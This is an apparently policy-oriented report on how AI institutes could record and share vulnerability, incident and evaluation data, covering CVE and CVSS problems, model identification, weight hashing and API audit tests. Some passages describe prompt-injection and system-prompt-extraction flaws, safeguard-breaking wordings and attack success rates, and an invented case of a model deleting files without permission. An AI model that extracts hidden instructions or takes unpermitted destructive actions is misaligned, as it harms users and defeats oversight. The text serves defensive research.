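This attack works over a network (AV:N) and is easy (AC:L). The attacker needs no account (PR:N) and no action by another person (UI:N). The damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw (S:C). It is small for confidentiality and integrity (C:L, I:L), and availability is unaffected (A:N). The official formula gives 7.2, which counts as high. A scorer who agrees on everything else but judges that the damage stays within the component (S:U) gets 6.5, which counts as medium.

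Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. They chose eight real flaws of common types, gave each person four of them to score, and asked for comments. They concentrated on three judgements that experts had told them were troublesome:

- **Scope (S).** For all five flaws where they examined it, about 60% of people chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08.
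- **Attack vector (AV).** For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF triggers, about 60% chose "local" and 40% "network". The PDF might arrive by e-mail, but the flaw is in a program on the victim's own computer. The official examples favour "local".
- **User interaction (UI).** For a website flaw that strikes anyone who opens a particular page, 58% thought that opening the page counted as an action by the user.

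Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings. The design of the questions explained more of the inconsistency than experience and knowledge of the manuals did, though about 30% of participants had never read the manuals. 80% considered CVSS useful, although 85% considered it inconsistent.

CVSS 4.0, released in November 2023, replaced the Scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. Such revisions let the maintainers fix a flawed metric, but they make old and new scores hard to compare.

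A vector is much more useful than a score because the receiver can see the judgements behind the score, change any it disagrees with and recalculate. An AI institute that receives only "severity: high" from abroad has even less information than a score would give it. ETSI's incident schema requires reports to include severity.

### The American backlog

Most CVE records contain little detail at first. For years, NIST's analysts tried to complete every record in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) by adding CPE names and their own severity score. Defenders worldwide came to depend on this work.

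NIST's analysts fell behind in early 2024 and have not caught up since. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to complete every record. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in critical software. It moved most of the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

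If NIST repeated its 2025 record this year, it would complete at most 42% of the 100,000 new entries. A scanner that relies on NIST's CPE names can miss the rest, unless the numbering authority supplied those names. NIST also orders its work by American priorities, so flaws in a program popular only in South Korea may wait a long time.

NIST has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the numbering authority has already scored. This avoids duplicate work, but when the authority also makes the product, its score may be the only one a defender sees.

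AI is a major cause of the flood. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that well-known organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding such flaws. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026, which the actual total passed with more than six weeks of the year left. Cybersecurity Dive noted that some of the reports developers receive are completely wrong.

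In August NIST asked the public how to modernise its vulnerability database, including with AI, and took replies until 13 October. AI institutes should probably also expect a flood of records, since AI agents can run evaluations and write up the results much faster than staff can check them. A format won't work at that volume if an analyst has to complete every record.

### The funding scare of April 2025

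On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its government funding for the CVE Program would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The contract was worth $57.8 million and could run until March 2026, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*.

Some members of the programme's board responded by announcing a CVE Foundation, meant to end the programme's dependence on "a single government sponsor" (quoted in Krebs on Security, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). CISA objects to private control, arguing that companies would put shareholders ahead of national security and that the agency should lead the programme itself. This argument is probably more persuasive to US officials than to EU officials.

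Funding for the CVE programme now looks safer. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract and that, according to her sources, the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. CISA has turned to the quality of the records, which needs improvement. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that MITRE acknowledged in November 2026 that 87% of its own recent records had inaccurate publication times. MITRE blamed an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. Anyone who has used those times to measure how fast companies disclose flaws will have to redo their analysis.

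The scare also encouraged alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened the European Union Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It has its own numbers, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that it still builds on CVE identifiers. The paper proposes a successor to CVE that several governments would fund and govern.

CIRCL, the centre in Luxembourg, went further with a decentralised system called GCVE. Each participating organisation gets a prefix and can then assign numbers without asking anyone. Prefix 0 is for existing CVE numbers, so CVE-2026-126767 is also GCVE-0-2026-126767, and old records did not need new numbers. If MITRE shut down, the other prefixes would still work. The drawback is that two organisations can give the same flaw different numbers, which is the problem CVE was created to solve.

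### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

The GitLab flaw shows that some AI flaws already fit the CVE system. The CVE rules don't let a numbering authority decide whether to assign a number based solely on a product's use of AI. In November 2026 CIRCL listed 29 records in the prompt injection class. One of them, CVE-2026-126767, describes a flaw that lets a logged-in user get an assistant to reveal its hidden instructions.

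These are flaws in applications. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook for such cases and thinks that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chip company NVIDIA, takes a firmer position. A practical reason for this view is that an application's maker can limit what the model may read or send, release a new version, and list that version in the record.

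AI institutes are often interested in flaws in the model itself. If a certain wording gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the flaw is not in any application, and the CVE Program has no obvious way to record it.

The line between software vulnerabilities and flaws in AI models isn't sharp. CVE-2019-20634 concerns an e-mail filter from the company Proofpoint, which used a machine learning model and put the model's scores in message headers. Attackers could collect the scores, train a copy of the model and use it to write e-mails that the original would let through. The flaw could be in the model, which attackers can fool, or in the software, which exposed the scores.

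Estimates of how many AI flaws have CVE numbers depend on what counts as an AI flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only two CVE numbers related to machine learning, one for the Proofpoint flaw and one for another flaw. That count is far too low if prompt injection is included.

The CVE Program's 2026 "Frontier AI Researcher" pilot lets researchers who find software flaws with advanced AI number their discoveries. The programme's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August record concerns about duplicates and credit in such work.

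### Databases and forms made for AI

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest thing to a CVE list for AI. Volunteers submit problems, and each gets a number and a category. It listed 13 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 27 from 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its organisers rebuilt it in 2026 for general-purpose AI, and at launch they published only reports, with no new vulnerability entries. The first reports on the 2026 list repeat existing CVE records about ordinary software used to run AI.

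AVID's best idea is to grade reports by their evidence:

| Type | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | One example or a handful |
| Advisory | Several incidents, described in words |
| Measurement | A number, with the data and metric behind it |
| Detection | A measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test |

A receiving institute would know at once that an "issue" proves a failure is possible but gives no idea how often it happens.

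MITRE also has an AI incident sharing scheme, connected to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. Its form has 53 fields, 15 of them required. The scheme focuses on attacks, so the visa forms case, which involved no attack, would not fit it well.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a common form for reporting AI flaws in 2025, and FLARE-AI turned it into working software in 2026. For this work, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. MITRE's form was the longest, and one of OpenAI's was the shortest, with 7 fields. Most forms collected little more than the model's name, though developers said they also needed the version, how the user accessed the model, and the location.

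Their own form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them compulsory. It asks early whether harm has happened and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, then shows only the relevant questions. The software writes the report as JSON and can send it to several developers and databases at once. Before this, a person who found a flaw in five companies' models had to fill in five different forms.

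The example report that Longpre and colleagues print shows that a report can follow a neat format and still be inaccurate or incomplete. Its version field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", but the description is about data that the attacker extracted from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program would file this report under the wrong model, and a person would have to read the text to notice. The impacts field contains only the word "documented".

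### Flaws that happen only some of the time

Several features of AI models make a copy of the CVE system hard to build. One is that many of their flaws are statistical. The GitLab flaw is either in a version or not. A model may comply with a dangerous request 3% of the time. If another institute tries the same request 50 times, the chance that it sees no failure at all is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

More than one time in five, it would wrongly conclude that the report was false. It needs 99 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

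Software also has unreliable flaws, such as those that can be exploited only if two operations happen to finish in the wrong order, and these get CVE numbers. People who report flaws can also learn to supply statistics. At a hacking conference in 2024, participants received a description of what a model should and shouldn't do, wrote statistically valid reports of violations, and took disputes to an independent panel. This answers most of the objection that AI flaws are too unreliable for the CVE model, provided the record has fields for attempts and failures.

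AI flaws also spread across models that share no code. One piece of text can break the safeguards of models from several companies. The rule about independent fixes suggests a separate number for each model, because each company must repair its own. That would bury defenders in numbers for what they see as one attack. A single number for the attack makes it resemble a CWE class, a type of mistake with many instances. A record could borrow from VEX instead, with one number for the attack and a status for each model. With invented values:

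```json
{
  "flaw": "flaw-88",
  "models": [
    { "model": "model-x-version-3", "status": "affected",
      "attempts": 500, "failures": 60 },
    { "model": "model-x-version-4", "status": "mitigated",
      "attempts": 500, "failures": 5 },
    { "model": "model-z-version-1", "status": "not tested" }
  ]
}
```

"Not tested" has to be a separate value, or readers will take silence about model Z as good news.

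Companies also disagree about which behaviour is a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied AI companies' policies on outside reports. More than 80% of the policies that mentioned data poisoning or model theft accepted reports about it, but companies fairly often excluded some other problems. Longpre and colleagues avoid the dispute by accepting every kind of report. That works for a reporting form, but an institute that counts flaws across countries will still need a common definition.

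The hardest objection is that a flaw may have no complete patch. In the example above, version 4 still fails about 1% of the time, and a slightly different wording might make it fail more often. A flaw can still have a record without a patch, since CVE numbers also cover products that their makers no longer repair. But the GitLab record is useful mainly because defenders can compare its version ranges with what they have installed. Most people reach AI models through a company's servers, where the company can change the model or its filters without changing the name. A defender then has no version to look up, and an institute that fails to reproduce a flaw can't tell whether the developer fixed it or the report was wrong.

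## Identifying the model a finding is about

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that its model, GPT-4o, had started to agree with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI traced the problem to a training update and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their results still held. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats such changes as routine maintenance.

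They define the problem with a little notation. An identifier i, such as a model name, leads a user to some configuration of the service. Which one may depend on the context c, meaning the date, the country or the user's account. Call that configuration r(i; c). The identifier is stable over a set of contexts C if

r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C

A model name can therefore be stable enough for one purpose but not for another. Two colleagues who test "GPT-4o" on the same afternoon may well be testing the same model. An institute in another country that tries to check their result eight months later, using another company's servers, needs the name to refer to the same model across dates, countries and hosts.

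### What can change under one name

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. One training run produces many versions of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots taken at various points and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Outside testers may get versions with or without the training that teaches a model to avoid harm. An institute that tests a model before release may therefore hold results about weights that no customer ever used.

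A hosting company can store the same weights less precisely by rounding them, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, so quantization saves a lot of money, but it also slightly changes nearly every weight.

Serving software can change a model's answers even when the weights are identical, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can therefore affect the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Software that groups requests from many users may add the numbers in a different order when the servers are busy. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model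 picks, and then the rest of the answer.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the user usually doesn't see. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the prompt on its website, claude.ai, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Someone who tested the model without that prompt would have got a worse result than the website's users do. Safeguards also include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Tools and scaffold matter because no model can file a visa application without web access.

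Aliases can also cause confusion. OpenAI can point the alias "gpt-4o" to a newer snapshot at any time, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is supposed to keep referring to the same snapshot. Some product names don't mention the model at all. For example, Claude Security, which looks for flaws in a customer's code, runs on Mythos 5.1.

### One model, released twice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the tests Anthropic published, gives Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

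Suppose an institute in one country tests Mythos, and ministries in another use Fable:

| Finding about Mythos | What it means for Fable |
|---|---|
| It can write a working attack on a web browser | Fable's weights have the same ability, but its safeguards may stop users from reaching it |
| It can't do a certain task, even with expert help | Fable probably can't either |
| It refuses 70% of a set of dangerous requests | Nothing. Someone has to test Fable |

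Findings about ability carry over less well in the other direction, because if Fable fails a task, the model may have been unable to do it or a safeguard may have blocked it.

Scores for the previous version, 5.1, suggest how much this matters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult science and engineering tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its older cybersecurity safeguards intervened. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the published description of the tasks doesn't mention cybersecurity. The gap is only about two standard errors, so chance may account for part of it. On two other tests, Fable got zero for every task where these safeguards intervened, so a low score there could reflect either weak abilities or oversensitive safeguards.

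When a safeguard stops Fable, another model often answers instead. In Anthropic's safety tests of 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after cybersecurity blocks and Claude Opus 5 after blocks in biology and AI research. These older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused, so Anthropic rated Fable, with its extra safeguards, as slightly less aligned than Mythos alone. Inferring what Fable refuses from its longer list of safeguards could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

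The safeguards also change while the name stays the same. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced an earlier version in June, reported that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the safeguards on average. Anthropic later revised the system card because a safeguard on AI development now passed requests to an Opus model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August. An institute's June measurement of how often "Claude Fable 5" refused biology questions would have been outdated by September.

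The name "Mythos 5.1" can refer to a model with different sets of safeguards. One passage of the system card describes it as having no safeguards, and another as having more permissive ones. For one set of behavioural tests, Anthropic ran it with every classifier except those for cybersecurity. Anthropic states in each section whether it tested Fable or Mythos, but a foreign institute that copied only the name into a record would lose the information about which safeguards were active.

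### What the available identifiers pin down

| Identifier | What it pins down | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model name | A product or a family of models | Nobody outside the company |
| Dated API snapshot | A version that the developer promises not to change | Only the developer |
| Package URL with a commit hash | All the files in a public repository at one moment | Anyone who can download them |
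| Hash of the weights | The exact contents of the files | Anyone who has the files |
| Signature on the weights | Who vouched for those files | Anyone who has the files and the signer's public key |
| SPDX or CycloneDX entry | Whatever its author filled in | Depends on whether it includes hashes |
| EU database entry | A high-risk AI system and its purpose | Most entries are public, but readers can't see which weights are running |
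| EU Model Documentation Form | A model and its public versions | The EU's AI Office, on request |

Dated snapshots are what most testers rely on for closed models. Ristea and Mavroudis checked how steady they are by using a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to some answers to identify the set-up that produced them. From March to May 2026 they sent the same prompt, with the same settings and from the same account, 11,600 times to each of six model names. These are four of them:

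| Name requested | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |

The alias "gpt-4o" and the August 2024 snapshot had 121 fingerprints in common, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed there. But even the steadiest snapshot had 37 fingerprints. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no name in their study led to a stable configuration, which is fair under their strict definition, since it includes hardware and serving software. Different fingerprints don't show that the weights changed, or that anyone would have noticed a difference in the answers. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers and is phasing the field out.

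Package URLs, which software defenders already use, work well for open models. One might look like this, with an invented model and a shortened commit:

```
pkg:huggingface/developer-a/model-x@559062ad
```

The part after the @ is a hash that covers every file in the repository on Hugging Face, the main website for open models. The hash is slightly too strict, since it also changes when someone corrects a typo in the instructions. It is useless for a model available only through an API.

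SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the parts in a program. Both now have fields for an AI model's version, hashes, training data and ancestor models. They would be a sensible place to put an identifier, but most of these fields are optional. The EU database doesn't help much either, because it registers high-risk systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and not the general-purpose models inside them.

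The EU's *Model Documentation Form* comes closer, with a field for a "unique identifier". Its example is "Llama 3.1-405B", but Meta published several sets of weights under that name, including one trained to follow instructions and one without that training. A separate field, "model authenticity", holds a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service, "where available". A web address shows where to reach the model, but the developer can replace the model at that address at any time.

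The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which contains the form, requires developers who sign it to update their documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model's release. The old documentation would help an institute work out which model an old finding was about. But the authenticity field goes only to the AI Office and, through it, to national authorities in the EU, who must keep it confidential. The code gives institutes elsewhere no right to see it.

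### Why the same weights can have different hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and any change to the file gives a completely different string. With SHA-256, the most common hash function, a file containing only the word "hello" gives a string that begins `2cf24dba`. Adding a line break after the word gives a string that begins `5891b5b5`.

This makes hashes good at detecting tampering and bad at recognising equivalent files. Imagine a model with only two weights, w1 = 1.5 and w2 = −2. Two programs save them as 32-bit numbers, but in a different order:

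```
File A (w1, then w2):  00 00 C0 3F   00 00 00 C0
File B (w2, then w1):  00 00 00 C0   00 00 C0 3F
```

Both files hold the same model, but their hashes are different. Real formats differ much more than these two files do. Two popular ones, safetensors and GGUF, use different names for the same tables of weights, and a GGUF file also contains the model's vocabulary. If one institute hashed the safetensors file and another hashed the GGUF file, they would conclude that they had different models.

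Institutes could agree to hash a model's weights instead of the file that stores them. Each would read out the weights, give the tables standard names, sort them, write every number in one agreed form and hash the result. This works when converting between formats loses no information, for example from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the hash, as it should, because the rounded model may behave differently. It would be simpler for the developer to list the hash of every file it publishes. Either way, the record has to state what the hash covers.

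A hash alone doesn't show who made a file, so the developer signs a list of the hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a stranger uploads a copy of a well-known model with a hidden change, its hash won't match the signed list. A valid signature from the developer doesn't show that the model is safe or that it is the same model the developer runs on its servers.

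### Committing to weights that stay secret

Developers of closed models won't hand over their weights, but they can commit to them:

1. The developer computes a hash h of the weights.
2. It picks a long random number n and computes c = SHA-256(n, h).
3. It gives c to the institutes and keeps n and the weights secret.
4. If a dispute arises later, an inspector at the developer's offices hashes the stored weights, receives n and recomputes c.

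If anyone has changed even one weight, the hash won't match. Without the random number, anyone could hash all the open models and find out whether a company's new closed model was an unmodified copy of one. The same method works for system prompts, where the random number matters more because an outsider could guess a short text and use its hash to confirm the guess.

Even before any inspection, two institutes that received the same c would know that the developer had committed to the same weights for both. The developer would have to use the same n for every institute, or identical models would appear to differ.

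A commitment doesn't prove that those weights produced a particular answer. Ristea and Mavroudis describe two ways to prove it. The developer can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that its operator can't alter unnoticed. The hardware records the weights and settings at the start and signs each answer with a key tied to that record. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a model with a certain hash produced the answer, without revealing the model. Both methods need the developer's help. Researchers are still working on the proofs, and the sealed hardware would be expensive to run at commercial scale. The hardware also offers no protection if the developer controls the whole system used to verify it.

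A signed record that covers the serving software will change with every software update, so an institute will get a stream of mostly meaningless warnings. The developer would do better to certify the weights separately from everything else.

### Testing whether an API model has changed

Institutes can also test a model without the developer's help by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers per prompt from each and used a statistical test to decide whether both sets came from the same model. They tried it on many kinds of change, such as rounding the weights or training the model further. For the median change, the test had a power of 77.4%, meaning it would detect the change about three times in four. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of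 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published.

That is a high share, but the test can't show why the answers differed, or whether the difference matters for safety.

Routine monitoring would be harder, because most models don't change in a given month. Suppose an institute checks 100 models, two of which have really changed, and tolerates a false alarm in 5% of checks. With a power of 77.4%, it should expect:

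- real alarms: 2 × 0.774 ≈ 1.5
- false alarms: 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

About three in four alarms would be false. If the institute tests the flagged models again with new prompts, it should get about 1.2 real alarms and 0.2 false ones, as long as the two rounds are independent. So an institute should never record "model changed" based on a single test.

A dishonest company can make detection harder still by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for this case. The tester gets one answer to each prompt from the API and many from a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and ranks the API's answer among the others. If both are the same model, the API's answer should be equally likely to fall at any rank. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so the company can't easily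 pick them out and send them to the right model. Any test still becomes less sensitive as fewer requests go to the other model. If only a tenth do, the average difference is a tenth as large, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several methods, including asking the model what it is. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the comparison showed that tests of the output alone were unreliable against subtle substitutions. Telling different models apart is easier. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight questions. However, they point out that a method for telling one company's model from another's may well miss a small change to either one.

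An institute usually has no trusted copy of a closed model, but it can save a large set of the model's answers on the day of its evaluation and compare later answers with them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret. If only the answers to the secret prompts change, the company may have tuned its model to pass the public check. Institutes could share such reference answers along with the evaluation, so that a colleague abroad could at least check for drift before relying on an old score.

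### Descendants and mixtures

Anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. The fine-tuned model's hash bears no resemblance to the original's, so a record needs a field for the parent model. The EU form has a field for "model dependencies", where the developer lists the models it modified. CycloneDX and SPDX can also record a model's ancestors. All of these rely on developers to declare the parent model honestly, which someone who has copied a model without permission is unlikely to do.

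A parent field lets an institute find every known descendant of a model with a serious flaw, though they may not all have the flaw. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so if the parent can explain how to make a toxin, that is a good reason to check its descendants. Fine-tuning removes refusals much more easily, sometimes by accident, so an institute shouldn't assume that a descendant has kept them. Under the EU's code, a company that modifies another company's model has to document only its modification, so the link to the parent's record is essential.

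Some models have several parents, because people can average the weights of two models or combine parts of them. The parent field therefore has to be a list. It should also record how the developer made the new model. A model trained to imitate another model's answers shares none of that model's weights and may have only some of its behaviors.

Other products use several models side by side, as Fable does with its fallbacks. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported scores close to those of Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't trigger and close to those of Opus 4.8 where they did. Results for such a product are an average. If a share f of requests goes to the fallback model, the product's overall failure rate is

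failure rate = (1 − f) × (rate of the main model) + f × (rate of the fallback model)

paddo reports that in one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 against a strong attacker, the fallback model gave 64% of the answers (f = 64%). Every successful attack came through those answers, and none came through Fable's own 2,826. If Anthropic made its classifiers less sensitive and f fell to 20%, the overall attack success rate could drop by more than two thirds without any change to either model. The drop might be smaller, because Fable would then face attacks that the fallback model used to receive.

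An institute that sees only "Fable 5.1" next to the result would attribute it to the wrong model. The record should list every model in the product and, if the developer discloses it, which model gave each answer.

### Joining an evaluation to an incident

These problems suggest an identifier in two parts. The model part stands for one set of weights. Only the developer knows when the weights change, so it should assign the label and attach a hash or a commitment:

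```json
{
  "model": "developer-a/model-x/3",
  "commitment": "sha256:9be4...",
  "derived_from": ["developer-a/model-x/2"]
}
```

The deployment part describes everything around the weights. Whoever writes the evaluation or incident report fills it in and writes "unknown" where necessary. Suppose the institute in Country A tests model X with access to a computer's command line. In 4 of 200 runs, the model deletes files that it had no permission to touch. Its record, with invented values, includes this:

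```json
{
  "evaluation": "country-a/run-204",
  "model": "developer-a/model-x/3",
  "deployment": {
    "served_by": "developer-a",
    "requested_name": "model-x-restricted",
    "date": "2026-10-05",
    "precision": "16-bit",
    "system_prompt": "none",
    "safeguards": "restricted-2",
    "other_models": [],
    "tools": ["command line"]
  }
}
```

Six weeks later, an AI assistant at a ministry in Country B deletes an archive of letters:

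```json
{
  "incident": "country-b/incident-17",
  "model": "developer-a/model-x/3",
  "deployment": {
    "served_by": "cloud-company-b",
    "requested_name": "model-x-latest",
    "date": "2026-11-20",
    "precision": "unknown",
    "system_prompt": "sha256:71c0...",
    "safeguards": "public-7",
    "other_models": ["developer-a/model-w/2"],
    "tools": ["command line", "e-mail"]
  }
}
```

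The two requested names differ, so a search for "model-x-latest" would not have found the evaluation, but a search for the model label does. Country B's institute learns that a model with the same weights deleted files during earlier testing, and it can ask Country A for the logs.

It can't conclude that the ministry's assistant will do this in 2% of cases, because nearly everything in the deployment part is different. It also needs to find out whether model X was responsible, because the assistant can pass requests to model W. If model W deleted the archive, the match is false. The cloud company's logs should show which model deleted it.

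The ministry's staff probably knew only that they were using "model-x-latest" on 20 November. That is enough to fill in the model label if the developer keeps a dated list of which model each alias pointed to and the cloud company passed requests to that alias unchanged.

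## Recording an evaluation result

Two institutes that agree on which model they mean can still misread each other's scores if the tests used different set-ups. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard set-up as 79%. An institute that received "Astra: 100%" from one country and "Fable: 79%" from another would put Astra 21 points ahead, although it is almost 9 points behind on the standard set-up.

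The 100% figure may well be the better guide to what Astra can do when someone builds the software around it carefully, but a reader needs to know which set-up produced each number.

### The five blocks of a record

Batzner and colleagues designed *Every Eval Ever* to work with existing harnesses, so testers can keep their own software and convert the results afterwards. By May 2026 its public collection held over 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Each record covers one run of one model and has up to five blocks.

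The source block records who produced the result and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. It should stop readers from counting a developer's own score as independent evidence, but contributors find it confusing. For example, the website LLM Stats republishes scores, and "third party" could describe either the website or whoever ran the test. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a list of comments collected by the research coalition behind the format, shows that this ambiguity was still unresolved in July 2026.

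The model block records the model's name and either the company that served the model or, if the testers ran it themselves, the program they used. Without the company or program, a reader may mistake a hosting fault for a fault in the model.

Temperature, maximum answer length and similar settings go in the generation block. If the contributor doesn't know a value, the software leaves it missing rather than filling in a default. A reader who assumed a temperature of 0 when it was 1 would expect the same answers every time, and might mistake ordinary randomness for a change in the model.

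The results block records each score with its direction, type and range. If the score is a level such as "medium", the record stores it as a number and includes a list of the levels, so readers can tell whether 2 is the middle of three levels or near the bottom of ten.

A metric's direction and range don't distinguish it from another metric with the same name. Llama-2-7B, for example, has two perplexities. If L is the model's total prediction error, its perplexity is e^(L / tokens) = 5.47 per token and e^(L / words) = 8.79 per word, which implies about 1.28 tokens per word. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has perplexities of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, or about 1.05 tokens per word. Comparing even two per-token figures can therefore mislead, because Llama's tokens are shorter and easier to predict. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word.

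The harness has its own field, which would have explained why LLaMA 65B had two different MMLU scores. It scored 63.7 on HELM, Stanford's harness, and 48.8 on lm-eval, from the research group EleutherAI. HELM scored the letter the model gave as its answer. At the time, lm-eval scored the option whose full text the model gave the highest probability. *Every Eval Ever* keeps both scores as valid records.

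The last block is an optional file of instance-level data. Each line records the prompt, answer and score for one question, along with the tool calls if the system is an agent. A line can also include a hash of the question and its reference answer, so an analyst can check that two institutes asked the same questions.

Such files also make it possible to separate hard questions from weak models. Batzner and colleagues did this for three tests with a standard model from educational testing:

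P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one point higher. The puzzles in a Wordle contest were harder than the science questions in GPQA Diamond, so the contest will probably remain useful for longer. This analysis required more than an overall score for each model.

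### Running old tests again

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every run in their collection with a mid-priced model would cost around $220,000, even if every test consisted of short questions. Most readers will therefore have to rely on old results. To check how closely such results can be reproduced, the researchers reran fourteen HELM tests on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They converted the official results and their own to the common format and compared the scores question by question.

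In 3 of the 42 combinations of model and test, no questions could be matched. All three involved Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but the questions themselves were all different. HELM draws them at random from a table, with a fixed starting point so that the draw is repeatable, but a newer version of pandas, a data library, had put the table's rows in a different order. The hashes revealed the problem, but anyone who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions.

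The largest disagreement among the other 39 was on a reasoning test, where Pythia's official answers were blank and scored zero. Pythia had answered, but each answer began with a line break, and the software was set to cut off the text at the first line break. In the rerun, which used different serving software, the answers weren't blank and some were right. The common format showed the blank answers but not the reason for them, which the researchers found in HELM's own files.

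On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The test uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 4%, this is 92%. The real comparison was a little more complicated, because the official files contained one answer per question and the new files contained five. Still, an institute that saw 8% of scores change on such a test would have no reason to suspect that the model was different.

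A few smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not determine their cause.

### Incomplete records and repeated runs

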